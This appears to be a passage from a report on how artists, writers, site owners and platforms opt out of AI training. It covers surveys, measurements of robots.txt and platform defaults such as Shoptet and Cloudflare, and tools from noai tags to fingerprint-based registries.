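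Many artists also have little time or money to spare. Illustratoren Organisation's *Berufssituation Illustrator:innen 2025* (2025) reports on 856 illustrators, nearly all members of this German professional association. A third turned over less than €12,000 from illustration in 2024. Among those who wanted more illustration work, 38 percent said administration and self-promotion held them back. Checking the AI settings of a portfolio host, a print shop and several social networks would add to that unpaid work. Some artists also fear that using the controls would lose them customers. One person in the survey by Liu and colleagues worried that robots.txt might hide a portfolio from search engines.

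Some artists may not use the controls because they don't mind AI training on their work, in which case their non-use is not a problem. The questionnaire offered "I don't mind AI training on my art" as a reason for not using robots.txt, but the researchers do not report how many people chose it. An earlier survey of artists, *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (2024), suggests that some would, since 51 percent of respondents did not need compensation for the use of their work in training. Many of them still cared who profited, however, so an artist who doesn't want payment may still want to refuse a company such as OpenAI. The most common choice, at 22.8 percent, was to want no money for themselves but to object to for-profit companies making money from their art.

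Members of the Animation Union may have a further reason not to use the controls. Animators often work for studios, and their portfolio sites may contain images whose copyright belongs to a previous employer. They might reasonably leave it to the studio to decide whether to opt out.

Indifference is unlikely to explain most of the gap among the surveyed artists, since 83 percent of them had already done something in response to AI art. It could explain more of the gap among site owners, who weren't surveyed. The evidence that creators lack controls or knowledge is much stronger, because the researchers tested the hosts directly and the artists said they didn't know how to use the controls.

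### Writers, photographers and artists in other countries

Surveys of other creators have mostly measured what they want, and fewer have measured whether they have tried to opt out. Opposition to AI training is broad, but its measured strength depends on how researchers found their respondents and what they asked.

Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 visual artists recruited between October 2025 and January 2026. They confirmed that the artists were professionals, for example by looking at their portfolios. Ninety-nine percent of the respondents disliked generative AI. More than two-thirds lived in the United States or Canada, so the survey does little to correct the geographical tilt. The researchers warn that a survey about AI's effects on work tends to attract people with strong, negative opinions.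 Disliking AI tools also doesn't necessarily mean wanting to set an opt-out.

German photographers are almost as united, and they were asked a more relevant question. Bauernschmitt (2026), in *Image Market*, surveyed 281 photographers and 21 picture agencies in January and February 2026, contacting them through ten professional associations. More than 90 percent of each group refused to supply pictures for AI training. When asked about the future, more than 90 percent of photographers still refused, but only 75 percent of agencies did. With only 21 agencies, the drop could be three or four firms, but it fits the pattern among publishers, where companies with large catalogues refuse until someone makes an offer.

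Members of the Association of Photographers (AOP), a British professional body, gave similar answers in a survey published in January 2026. Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* reports that 89.9 percent had no interest in licensing their work for training, up 5.8 percentage points in a year. According to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026), 85.3 percent wanted AI developers to need a rights holder's agreement first, instead of relying on an opt-out. These percentages are all consistent with a small sample of 129 people. The association is also campaigning on the issue, and its financial figures need care because AOP's *Brave New World?* gives a 142 percent fall in income, although income cannot fall by more than 100 percent.

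Writers in Britain are more open to a deal. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which collects and pays out money for secondary uses of writers' work, published its survey as *A Brave New World?*, which is unrelated to the photographers' campaign. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey* reports that 77 percent did not know whether AI developers had used their work, and so had little reason to look for a way to refuse. About 81 percent would welcome a collective licence, under which a society sells permission on behalf of many writers, and 72 percent wanted to keep the right to opt out of it. ALCS would be a natural candidate to run such a licence.

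Some creators do find out, often because an organisation or a court case prompts them. In *EU-Konsultation zur DSM-RL* (2026), its response to an EU consultation, the German designers' association Allianz deutscher Designer describes members who heard about a photographer's lawsuit against LAION, a German non-profit that compiles image collections for AI training, and then searched its database for their own pictures. The association does not say how many members did so.

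Book authors, like the invented novelist in the first section, face an additional problem because they seldom control the files or websites through which their books reach the public. In answer to the same consultation, the European Writers' Council (2026) wrote that the book sector has no functioning opt-out system, though it lists several methods in use, including robots.txt, metadata and a scheme that ties a rights declaration to a fingerprint of the text. It also states that AI developers ignore or delete all the reservations that European writers and translators make. The council can't know this about every reservation, and some crawlers do obey robots.txt. Its complaint about the lack of a common system is more credible, since it concerns the council's own members.

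Counts of writers who have reserved their rights would be better evidence than statements from their associations. Verian's *DSM Directive Survey*, a questionnaire for authors about the EU's 2019 copyright directive, includes a question on whether they know of AI developers using their work. A British collection of surveys from 2023 to 2025 covers musicians and actors, but The Stage's *On the brink arts leaders ramp up warnings over AI use* describes the collection's findings mainly in terms of lost jobs and income.

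There is less research on artists in Asia, but it suggests that attitudes toward AI can change. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) followed a small group of Chinese painters from 2021 to 2025. They resisted AI tools at first, adopted them for practical reasons between 2022 and 2024, and had second thoughts in 2025. Some feared that developers would scrape their work without consent, and one pointed to the lack of proper laws. A painter who uses an AI tool may still object to their work being used to train it, so figures on AI use among artists are weak evidence of how many would opt out.

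### What creators do instead

Of the 203 artists, 169 (83 percent) had taken some action because of AI art. About 120 of those 169 (71 percent) used Glaze, roughly 11 times the number who had used robots.txt on their own websites. *Studying Comics at Scale with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that Glaze makes small changes to a picture's pixels so that an AI model trained on it learns the artist's style incorrectly. A related tool, Nightshade, alters pictures so that they damage the models that train on them.

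Neither tool is an opt-out, because neither communicates anything to developers. But they solve the problem of control, because an artist can use them without a host's permission. She can run Glaze on her own computer before she uploads a picture, and the changes stay in the file when it appears on a client's website or is reposted on social media. Glaze's popularity also suggests that artists are willing to make an effort, since treating every picture takes more work than turning on a switch once.

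Two facts weaken that inference. The University of Chicago members of the research team had developed Glaze, and they recruited through networks where artists were likely to know of it. Jiang and colleagues note that researchers still know little about how artists in general use such tools. How well the tools work is also in dispute. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) cites research finding that the changes such tools make to images cannot reliably protect artists.

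*How Can Visual Artists Protect Their Work from AI Crawlers?*, UC San Diego's summary of the survey, reports that 60 percent of surveyed artists had cut back on the work they share online and 51 percent posted only low-resolution pictures. These figures differ slightly from those in the paper, so they are best read as approximate. Other artists added watermarks, deleted old work or joined with colleagues to press for change. One left school for a year to reconsider an artistic career. An illustrator in the survey by Jiang and colleagues stopped using Adobe's software for fear that the company would train AI on clients' work.

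All of these measures have drawbacks, and posting less is hardest on people who find their customers online. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists who refuse generative AI, recommends that platforms provide clear opt-outs by default, so that artists would not have to choose between being seen and being scraped. Most illustrators face this choice. Of those who answered the Illustratoren Organisation survey, 92 percent used their own website to win clients and 89 percent used social media.

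Some of the artists Liu and colleagues surveyed had moved from Instagram to Cara, a portfolio and social platform they thought protected them better. When asked to name up to three platforms that mattered most to them, 93 percent of the German illustrators who seek clients on social media named Instagram and 4 percent named Cara. An illustrator who leaves Instagram over AI training therefore gives up a platform where nearly all her competitors look for work.

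## Opt-outs set by hosts and platforms

When a host writes an artist's robots.txt file, the host decides whether AI crawlers may access the site, and the artist may never learn what it decided. The same is true for many shops, newsletters and personal sites. Lawenda measured how many opt-outs come from hosts and platforms rather than site owners. On his lists of Czech and Slovak websites, a single shop platform had produced most of the opt-outs.

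### Five national webs

Lawenda started from the domains ending in .pl, .cz, .sk, .hu and .de that Common Crawl recorded between July and September 2026, and extended the Polish list using older crawls and links. In October he visited every domain, and 3,445,751 responded. The lists hold 13.4 percent of the registered domains in Germany and 31.0 percent of those in Poland, with the other three countries in between.

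At each site he fetched the robots.txt file, the tags on the home page and three rarer files in which owners can state terms for AI. He counted an opt-out if robots.txt barred a named generative AI crawler from the whole site, or if the site carried a tag, signal or written statement refusing AI training or text and data mining. He did not count rules that barred every crawler from a site.

To learn who had written each opt-out, he matched the files against the templates that platforms and hosts supply. Some templates include the opt-out by default, though customers can remove it, and others include it only if the customer switches it on. If a file matched no template but was identical on two or more sites, he attributed it to a plugin or a copied list. He classed the rest as individual files.

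| Sites examined | Sites that opt out | Share of opt-outs from platform defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Czech list | 3.82% | 78% |
| Slovak list | 2.94% | 71% |
| Polish list | 2.08% | 15–20% |
| Hungarian list | about 1.0% | 15–20% |
| German list | 0.70% | 15–20% |
| Random sample of Slovak domains | 4.30% | 30% |

The Hungarian rate is calculated from Lawenda's comparison between countries. The extra sources raise the Polish rate, which drops to 1.32 percent on the part of the list that he built the same way as the other lists.

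The high Czech and Slovak rates come from Shoptet, a platform for online shops. Its template opts shops out of AI training and allows search unless the merchant changes the setting. Lawenda opened a trial shop in November and found those values already selected. He also compared archived copies of 25 shops and found that the opt-out had appeared in 23 of them between mid-August and mid-September 2026. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech rate would drop from 3.82 to 0.84 percent and the Slovak rate from 2.94 to 0.88 percent. A count of Czech opt-outs in July would therefore probably have found less than a quarter as many.

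In Lawenda's statistical model, platforms account for 90 percent of the difference between the Czech and German rates and 84 percent of the difference between the Slovak and German rates. Differences in national law or owners' attitudes can explain little of either gap.

Defaults reach far more sites than optional settings do. The Polish platform IdoSell blocks AI crawlers unless merchants allow them, and 95.2 percent of 2,558 shops on the platform block them. Between 60 and 67 percent of the Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops on Shoptet carry that platform's default refusal. About 1 percent of Shoptet shops permit every use, and the rest have no line about AI use. Lawenda does not explain the missing lines, but it seems unlikely that a third of the merchants deleted a line only weeks old. No opt-out setting that owners have to switch on reached more than 2.1 percent of a vendor's sites.

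Fewer owners wrote their own rules than there are individual files. A check found that software had generated 43 percent of these files. After Lawenda removed trivial differences between files, such as the site's name, only 0.23 to 0.44 percent of sites still had individual files.

### The sites that Common Crawl misses

Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so sites that block its crawler, CCBot, rarely appear in its archive or in any list drawn from it. A researcher who uses such a list to count sites that opt out will therefore miss many of them.

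Lawenda could measure the loss in Slovakia because its registry publishes the names of all 493,505 registered .sk domains. He drew 10,000 at random. His Common Crawl list contained 2,254 of them, and he crawled the other 7,746. Of the 10,000, 7,787 sites answered, and 4.30 percent of those opted out. The rate was 2.94 percent among sites on the list and 4.78 percent among sites missing from it.

Blocks on CCBot explain most of that gap. They appeared on 2.75 percent of the sites missing from the list and 0.35 percent of the listed ones. Opt-outs that did not name CCBot were about equally common in the two groups, at 2.59 and 2.03 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The list missed about a third of Slovak opt-outs.

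Platform defaults produced 101 of the sample's 335 opt-outs, or 30 percent, compared with 71 percent on the list. Individual files produced 156, or 47 percent. The list overstates the platforms' share because Shoptet's line does not block CCBot, so its shops stay on the list, while sites whose owners paste in rules against many AI crawlers drop off it. The 30 percent is therefore the better estimate for Slovakia, and the Czech figure of 78 percent would probably also fall if the Czech registry published its domains for sampling.

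Some companies block AI crawlers on a site's behalf by refusing to send them pages. Cloudflare is the largest example. The table omits these refusals because they leave no trace in the files that Lawenda collected.

### Cloudflare's files and blocks

*Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Cloudflare employees Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, reports that more than 20 percent of the web sits behind the company's network. Cloudflare can add a refusal to a customer's robots.txt file and can block crawlers before they reach the site. The two tools have different users and default settings.

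The file-writing service is called managed robots.txt, and customers have to switch it on. Cloudflare (2025) reported that more than 3.8 million domains used it in September 2025. In Lawenda's five countries, between 0.32 and 2.09 percent of the sites behind Cloudflare used it in October 2026.

In September 2025 Cloudflare also introduced Content Signals, which state what a crawler may do with a page after fetching it. The managed file contains these lines:

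```
User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes,ai-train=no
Allow: /
```

The "search" signal covers building a search index, and "ai-train" covers training or fine-tuning a model. A third signal, "ai-input", covers feeding pages to a model as it answers a question. The managed file omits "ai-input", so it sets no preference about live answers. A crawler that does not read Content Signals gets only "Allow: /", which opens the whole site. Cloudflare therefore also named a fixed list of training crawlers in the file and blocked them in its network.

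In July 2026 Cloudflare added a fourth signal, "use=reference", to the files of everyone who had already enabled the service. It permits a crawler to index and excerpt a page and link back to it, but not to reproduce it in full. Cloudflare decided what the files said apart from the refusal of training, which the customers had chosen.

Lumar's *Content Signals*, documentation from a company that audits websites, reported in July 2026 that no crawler operator had promised to honour these signals. This matters most for Shoptet's merchants, whose refusals consist of a Content Signals line. The Shoptet files with a refusal are otherwise identical to those without one. Content Signals make up 81 percent of the Czech opt-outs and 75 percent of the Slovak ones on Lawenda's lists. The shared name that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted is a different line, so Shoptet's merchants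 will not benefit from it unless Shoptet adds it too.

Cloudflare can block crawlers in its network even if they ignore opt-out requests, provided it recognises them. Rijo reports that 17 percent of Cloudflare's sites block AI training and under 1 percent block search crawlers (*Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, 2026). In October 2024, Liu and colleagues found that 5.7 percent of popular Cloudflare sites used the blocking option.

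The rise does not show that three times as many owners made a decision, because the older figure covers only popular sites and because Cloudflare began blocking training crawlers on new domains in July 2025 unless the owner chose otherwise. Lawenda describes this as a question Cloudflare asks when a customer adds a domain. Some of the 17 percent therefore sought out the block and others accepted Cloudflare's suggestion, but the proportions are unknown.

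If Cloudflare carries a fifth of all websites, 17 percent of its sites would be about 3.4 percent of the web, more than twice the 1.3 percent of sites on Lawenda's lists that opt out in a file. The comparison is rough, because Cloudflare may count sites differently and some sites opt out both ways, but it suggests that counts of robots.txt files now miss many opt-outs.

### How Cloudflare's defaults changed in 2026

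Cloudflare has since withdrawn its default for most new customers. In July 2026, Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* announced that from 15 September new domains would block training crawlers, and AI agents acting for users, on pages with ads. Seven weeks later, Lee's *Say it once* announced different default settings. New customers now get no restrictions on AI crawlers unless they tick a box stating that they earn money from pages with ads, which sets training to "Disallow".

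Lee's reason was that businesses want different things. A furniture shop may want AI companies to train on its pages so that chatbots recommend its sofas, whereas a publisher may want readers from search but no AI training on its pages.

The box suits the invented local news site from the first section, if that site carries ads. It does little for an illustrator who lives on commissions. If she moved her portfolio to her own domain, she would have no ads to declare, and her site would be open to training crawlers by default. Cloudflare's test identifies sites that earn money from page views, but many creators earn money in other ways.

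Site owners also have to keep track of changes in what a setting does. Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler for both search and training. Lee and Becker had planned to block these crawlers from every site that blocked training, which would have removed those sites from search results. *Have it both ways* (2026) instead presents an arrangement between Cloudflare and the three companies. Cloudflare's "Disallow AI Training" setting blocks the training-only crawlers of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, lets the three mixed crawlers in for search, and writes a no-training preference into robots.txt. Cloudflare switched existing training blocks to this setting.

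The stricter "Block" setting still exists and now shuts out the three mixed crawlers even for search. An owner who remembers "Block" from 2025 as a harmless way to refuse training could now choose it and disappear from Google search. Under "Disallow", Google, Apple and Microsoft still collect the pages, and the owner relies on those companies not to train on them. Microsoft will not read the new rule until early 2027.

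Only whoever manages the domain can use any of these controls. An artist whose portfolio is on a host's own address cannot use them, even if the host is a Cloudflare customer.

### What platforms do with their users' work

A setting on a social or publishing platform may cover the platform's own training, its sales of users' content to AI companies, or access by outside crawlers, but few settings cover all three. *Can you stop AI companies from training on what you write?* (Folgner, 2026) covers the main services as of August 2026, quotes some of their help pages and shows the settings screens.

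| Platform | What the platform does | What the user can change | Effect on outside crawlers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substack | States that it does not train on its writers' work | A switch that asks AI tools not to train, which the writer has to turn on | Only on tools that respect the request |
| LinkedIn | Trains on posts, but not on private messages | A switch that is set to allow training in the US | None |
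| Facebook and Instagram | Meta trains on adults' public posts, photos and captions | In the US, an objection form with no guarantee of success; in Europe, an enforceable right to object | None, though a private account hides later posts |
| Reddit | Licenses users' posts to AI companies | Nothing | None |

Some website builders instead offer a setting aimed at outside companies. Squarespace has a checkbox for blocking AI crawlers, which is unticked by default, and WordPress.com has a setting named "Prevent third-party sharing".

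The term "AI setting" can mislead because the settings in the table apply to different companies. A LinkedIn member who turns off training opts out only of LinkedIn's own training. A Substack writer who turns on the opt-out asks other companies not to train on the publication, and Substack warns that this may make it harder to find in AI tools. None of the settings works retroactively, since a company cannot remove a post from a model already trained on it.

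Default settings also tend to follow the platform's interests. LinkedIn and Meta build AI models and turn training on by default. Reddit sells access to its users' posts and offers no individual control. In a survey by Sinha and Li that Hingle cites, 44 percent of respondents said they would never accept the bulk sale of their content, and another 40 percent would consider it only for payment.

Few ordinary creators can spare the effort to work out a platform's position. Quintais and colleagues, whose research Hingle also summarises, found that platform terms have grown more complex and are now spread across several documents and versions. They also found that Meta's Rights Manager, a tool for claiming one's work when others post it, was in practice out of reach for small creators and useful mainly to large institutions. Meta's objection form is open to individuals, but Folgner had to go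 through several layers of privacy pages to reach it. A US illustrator who wants to be certain that her new pictures won't be used for AI training can make her Instagram account private, but then potential clients can't see them.

No platform in the table seems to have published how many users changed a setting. The nearest evidence comes from website builders and shop platforms, where researchers can see the result of the setting in public files. In the five countries Lawenda studied, 0.19 percent of live Squarespace sites had turned on the opt-out.

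### Who gains from protective defaults

Defaults should help ordinary creators most, because a news group with engineers would block crawlers anyway, while a person who has never heard of robots.txt would keep whatever the host provides. Lawenda's data support part of this argument. Across the five countries, popular sites opted out at 3.6 to 13.0 times the rate of unranked ones. When he excluded sites with platform templates, the gap widened to between 6.5 and 15.9 times. Platform defaults had narrowed the gap because few of the shops that received them are popular enough to be ranked.

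His contrast between 60–95 percent for defaults and at most 2.1 percent for optional settings probably exaggerates what a default would add for artists, because most of his sites belong to people with no particular reason to refuse. Among the artists' Squarespace sites that Liu and colleagues examined, 17 percent had turned on the opt-out, about 90 times the rate among Squarespace sites in the five countries. The two groups also differ in country and date, but artists clearly use the opt-out more than most people.

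If a portfolio host had 10,000 artists who behaved like the Squarespace artists, an optional switch would protect about 1,700 of them. A default opt-out that held as well as those on Shoptet or IdoSell would protect between 6,000 and 9,500, roughly four to six times as many. That is far less than the thirtyfold or greater difference in Lawenda's figures.

Most creators who would gain from such defaults are not on the platforms that have them. Shoptet and IdoSell serve shops, and some merchants may prefer the opposite setting, as Lee's furniture example suggests. IdoSell's default is riskier for those merchants because it keeps out AI robots in general, while Shoptet's refuses only training. Illustrators and photographers look for clients on Instagram, where the default favours Meta.

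The claim holds when a host or platform refuses AI training by default, crawlers obey the refusal, and creators post their work there. Carbonmade, a portfolio host that refused AI crawlers for all its users, probably comes closest to meeting these conditions, but few of the artists in the directories used it.

### Whether a default is anyone's decision

A refusal that Shoptet writes for thousands of merchants is weak evidence of what any of them wants. Only about 1 percent of Shoptet's shops permit every use, but this does not show that the rest want to refuse, because the inertia that stops owners from turning a refusal on will also stop them from turning it off. Lawenda calls such a signal "delegated consent" and suggests surveying owners on hosted platforms to learn whether they know the setting exists.

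Developers could use this as a reason to ignore defaults. Lawenda cites Do Not Track, a browser setting that asked websites not to track people across the web, as a sign that such requests work only when recipients accept them as the user's own choice. Site owners can also accidentally undermine their own opt-outs. Lee writes that some crawlers ignore a robots.txt refusal when the site's network rules let them in, or try to get around those rules. Since August 2026, Cloudflare has offered to rewrite robots.txt automatically to match the network rules, and it turns this on for new customers.

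But the objection applies equally to sites with no opt-out. A merchant whose platform sets no opt-out hasn't made a decision either, yet developers treat the lack of one as permission. If only deliberate choices counted, most of the web's apparent consent to training would be as doubtful as Shoptet's opt-outs.

Under the EU's text-and-data-mining exception, only rights holders who object have to act. To be excluded, a work must be "expressly reserved", and Lawenda notes that the law has not settled whether a platform's default can meet that condition. In December 2025, a Hamburg appeal court treated an image agency's reservation as the photographer's own, where the agency held a contractual licence from him. A portfolio host with a similar contract could perhaps make the same argument for its artists. A shop platform would find it harder, because merchants often don't own the copyright in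 the manufacturers' photographs they use.

Platforms could make a stronger case that an opt-out is the customer's choice by asking the customer. Lawenda compares a default that the platform discloses, a question at sign-up, and no default. Disclosed defaults reach the most sites, but a sign-up question leaves better evidence of a choice if it is about AI training. Cloudflare's newest question is whether the domain earns money from pages with ads, so an owner who ticks the box refuses AI training by answering a question about advertising.

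## Opting out work by work: tags, metadata and registries

A platform's refusal protects only the copies on that platform. If a café that hired the invented illustrator posts her drawing on its own website, the café's robots.txt file governs that copy, and the café has probably never thought about AI crawlers. A blogger who reposts the drawing creates a third copy under a third set of rules. Spawning, the start-up behind the best-known opt-out registry, writes in *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* that people have to register a refusal for each web address where a picture appears, and that they have no effective way to refuse every image that looks like it.

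Several tools try to attach the refusal to the work. Others that people often list alongside them still attach it to a website.

### Tags and files that stay with the website

In November 2022 the art-sharing site DeviantArt introduced two tags for a page's code, where ordinary visitors don't see them:

```
<meta name="robots" content="noai, noimageai">
```

The "noai" tag opts everything on a page out of AI training, and "noimageai" opts out only the pictures. Liu and colleagues found "noai" on only 17 of the 10,000 most popular sites in 2024. Lawenda's crawl of ordinary sites included home-page tags in its totals for all opt-outs. Those totals were below 1 percent in Germany and, without Shoptet's template, in the Czech Republic, so the share of sites with "noai" on their home pages was also below 1 percent.

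Download software can miss a tag even when it is written correctly. The program img2dataset, which developers use to download large image collections, skips a picture if the server sends "noai" in the header that accompanies the file. It does not check the code of the surrounding page, which is the only place many site owners can put the tag.

Spawning devised ai.txt, a file that a site operator places beside robots.txt to allow or refuse training on each type of material, such as images or text. Spawning intended developers to check the file when they download a picture, not when they first record its address. The timing matters because collections such as LAION's list addresses, and developers fetch the pictures later, when the owner may have changed their mind. Hoffmann and colleagues found that few sites use newer files like this one.

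French publishers developed the TDM Reservation Protocol, or TDMRep, in a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium. The consortium sets web standards, but a community group's output is not one of them. A site operator can put a file like this on the server:

```
[{
  "location": "/images/",
  "tdm-reservation": 1,
  "tdm-policy": "https://example.com/licence.json"
}]
```

The 1 reserves the rights in everything in the images folder. The last line links to the terms on which the owner would allow mining, such as payment. Publishers can also write the reservation into an EPUB or PDF file, so the invented novelist's e-book could include his refusal if his publisher added it.

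In the Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI* (2026), a technology trade association argues that TDMRep does nothing on a website that robots.txt cannot do, and that a site could reserve its rights in its TDMRep file while allowing GPTBot in robots.txt. TDMRep's licence link does go beyond robots.txt, but the association is right that a crawler cannot act on a requirement to pay unless someone reads the terms.

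### Refusals inside the file

Photographers have long stored captions, credits and copyright notices in their picture files, using metadata fields that the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC) defines. Since 2023 the IPTC standard has included a data mining field in which the owner can prohibit AI training. CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, asked the European Commission in June 2026 to recognise IPTC metadata as an established opt-out. Its members would benefit immediately because they already fill in IPTC fields as part of their work.

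The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has a more elaborate format, in which a camera or editing program attaches a signed record of where a file came from and how it was changed. The Creator Assertions Working Group, a related body, lets creators add a statement about AI training to that record. The signature exposes tampering with the record, but anyone can remove the whole record. The signature also doesn't establish who owns the copyright, since a photographer's camera may sign a picture that belongs to an agency. The Disruptive Competition Project says C2PA left identity out on purpose, after human rights groups warned of the danger to journalists and whistleblowers. A creator who wants her name attached to a refusal is therefore asking for a feature that other users have good reason to avoid.

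Both formats fail when a work is reposted. If the illustrator uploads a drawing with the refusal in its metadata to a social network that strips metadata, anyone who copies the drawing from there gets no refusal. If the metadata survives, every old copy keeps the refusal, even if she later sells the copyright or agrees to a licence. The trade association makes both points to defend robots.txt, which its members prefer. But the first point is undisputed, and advocates of registries also use it to argue for registries.

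An opt-out can be stored outside the file it covers. In a presentation for WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, proponents of TDM·AI suggested binding the opt-out to a fingerprint of the work and publishing it in open registries.

| Tool | Where the refusal is | What happens when someone reposts the work |
|---|---|---|
| noai tag | Page code | The refusal stays behind |
| ai.txt | Website file | The refusal stays behind |
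| TDMRep | Website file, page code, or e-book or PDF | It travels only if it is inside the e-book or PDF |
| IPTC data-mining field | Picture file | It travels until a site strips the metadata |
| C2PA training statement | Signed record in the file | It travels until a site strips the record |
| TDM·AI | Public registry | It still applies, if the developer looks it up |

None of these tools has wide support. The German digital industry association Bitkom (2026) told the Commission that its members had experience with TDMRep, ai.txt and the C2PA statements. But Bitkom's *Technical TDM Opt Out Solutions* concludes that none of the seven tools it examined has significant market adoption. Bitkom's members include companies that would have to read these signals, so they have reasons to call the tools immature. Low adoption still matters to creators, because a field that developers don't read offers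 no protection. The Commission is trying to agree on a list of protocols that developers should respect.

### Spawning's registry

Spawning has the longest record of running an opt-out registry. It began with a website called Have I Been Trained, where artists could search LAION-5B, a collection of image links used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, and mark pictures they wanted removed. In December 2022 Spawning announced that Stability AI, the generator's developer, would leave out marked pictures when it trained Stable Diffusion 3. According to VentureBeat, Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, said the company believed it had no legal reason to leave them out, and he predicted that most people would opt in over time.

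The deadline passed on 3 March 2023. *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023), by the European think tank Open Future, reports that individuals had opted out a little over 40,000 artworks through the website, while more than 79 million others came through partnerships with platforms such as ArtStation and large rights holders such as Shutterstock.

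Individuals therefore made about one in 2,000 of the opt-outs. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology used the figure to argue that generative AI creates collective problems, which developers cannot solve by handing responsibility to individuals. The split is strong evidence that opting out took individuals more effort, since an artist had to find her pictures in a huge collection while Shutterstock could opt out a whole catalogue at once. It is weaker evidence about who benefited, because ArtStation's pictures belong largely to individual artists and Shutterstock sells the work of many photographers.

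Bulk requests also left most of the collection untouched. The Decoder estimated that the 80 million opt-outs covered about three percent of the more than two billion LAION images that Stable Diffusion used. Individual requests alone would have removed about 0.002 percent. Because the opt-outs applied to entries in LAION's list, a picture that an artist had marked at one web address could remain in the collection at another.

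Stability AI's promise is the clearest commitment that Spawning won from a developer. Artists cannot easily check whether Stability AI kept it, because the company did not publish a list of the pictures it used to train Stable Diffusion 3.

The registry's current status is uncertain. The catalogue entry *Spawning Do Not Train Registry* on datalicenses.pages.dev labels it a work in progress, and the latest update listed is from September 2025. Spawning has also moved into supplying data. Its *Announcing Source.Plus* describes a platform where developers can assemble and download collections of non-infringing media for training. An artist who adds a picture to the registry today would struggle to find out which developers still consult it.

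### OpenAI's Media Manager

On 7 May 2024, OpenAI promised a tool called Media Manager that would let creators claim their works and state whether OpenAI could train on them. OpenAI said the tool would recognise copyrighted text, images, audio and video across many sources, which would have dealt with reposted copies. Goldman (2024) reported in *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works* that OpenAI planned to release it by 2025, and that critics immediately objected that it ignored the company's past scraping.

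OpenAI did not release the tool by the deadline. It last gave an update in August 2024, when a spokesperson said the tool was still in development, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025). The blog post *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (2025) quotes a former employee who told TechCrunch, "I don't think it was a priority".

Ed Newton-Rex, who runs a non-profit that certifies AI companies for training on licensed data, expected little from Media Manager even if OpenAI released it. "Most creators will never even hear about it, let alone use it," he said, and he predicted that OpenAI would still cite it in its defence. Spawning's 40,000 individual requests suggest he was right that most creators would not use such a tool. The robots.txt signal that OpenAI backed in October 2026 does not replace Media Manager, because it covers only the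 site that carries it.

### The European Commission's registry study

A developer that builds its own registry can also abandon it. A public registry would avoid that risk. In February 2025 the Commission put out a tender for a *Study to assess the feasibility of a central registry* (2025) of opt-outs from text and data mining, and it published the results in July 2026.

The researchers used desk research, interviews, a survey and a workshop with the groups affected. Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study* reports that they found existing opt-outs "frequently fragmented, unevenly implemented and, in many cases, insufficiently effective in practice". Developers complained that the signals they read can contradict each other.

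An EU study concluded that an EU registry for AI training opt-outs is technically feasible and should begin with a pilot. *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* (Preiss, 2026) describes the pilot as a central search tool linked to industry or national bodies, which would handle the registrations. The registry would not store works, run a licensing marketplace or decide who owns a work. It would also leave existing identifiers, such as the ISBN for books, in place.

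Its central technology is the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), an open standard since 2024. Unlike an ISBN, which someone assigns to an edition, an ISCC is calculated from the file itself, so anyone with a copy can generate it. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *TDM registry* describes how the parts would fit together. It calls the potential of fingerprinting "unmatched" but also says that a registry would not solve the whole problem.

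### Registering a drawing and looking it up

To register, the illustrator would run her drawing through an ISCC program. Some versions run inside a web browser, so she would not have to send the picture to anyone. She would then create a registry record under the resulting code and state her refusal in it.

The code has several parts. One comes from descriptive details such as the title, where they exist. Another, the content-code, comes from what the picture looks like, and a third is for similarity of meaning. Others come from the file's raw data, and one of these changes if anyone alters the file at all. If the café saves the drawing as a smaller file, the parts that depend on the exact data will change, but the content-code will stay nearly the same.

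A developer who collects the café's copy would calculate its code and send it to the registry. The registry would match the code to the illustrator's entry and return the refusal, and the developer would drop the picture before training. The developer can make this check only after obtaining the file. The researchers also described a separate list of websites that developers could exclude before crawling, which would work much like robots.txt.

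Whether a copy counts as a match depends on how much difference the registry allows between its content-code and the original's. In its usual short form, a content-code is 64 bits long. Suppose the code for the café's copy differs from the original's in three bits. Codes for two unrelated pictures would differ in about 32, because each pair of bits is about as likely to differ as to match. The registry might count up to four differences as a match, or up to eight to catch more heavily edited copies.

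The choice of limit matters at scale. Suppose a developer checks two billion pictures against a registry of 80 million entries, the number Spawning collected. If the codes of unrelated pictures were random, a limit of four would produce about 6,000 accidental matches. A limit of eight would produce about 44 million, so the developer would wrongly discard about two percent of its pictures. Accidental matches would probably be more common in practice, because many pictures share a composition and so have similar codes. Longer codes would reduce them.

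A fingerprint may not survive as much editing as the Kluwer post suggests. The post says that ISCC can recognise a work after cropping and minor edits, but the study, as Pinsent Masons quotes it, refers more modestly to changes of file name or format and "near-identical copies". If someone crops the drawing to a single face, the arrangement of light and dark across the picture changes, and the match may fail. Similarly, a pirated copy of the invented novelist's whole book should match his entry, but a chapter posted on a forum has too little in common with the full text to produce a similar code.

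CommonsDB, an EU-funded pilot registry built on ISCC, records public domain and openly licensed works rather than opt-outs. *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem* (Keller and Posth, 2026) reports more than 6.6 million verified declarations. CommonsDB shows that an institution can build and run a registry of that size, but it does not test whether a registry can handle disputed opt-outs, because people have little reason to dispute entries such as a museum's scan of an old print. Keller and Posth helped to build CommonsDB, and Posth's company, Liccium, works on registry technology, so both have an interest in registries succeeding.

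### Who could register, and who would believe them

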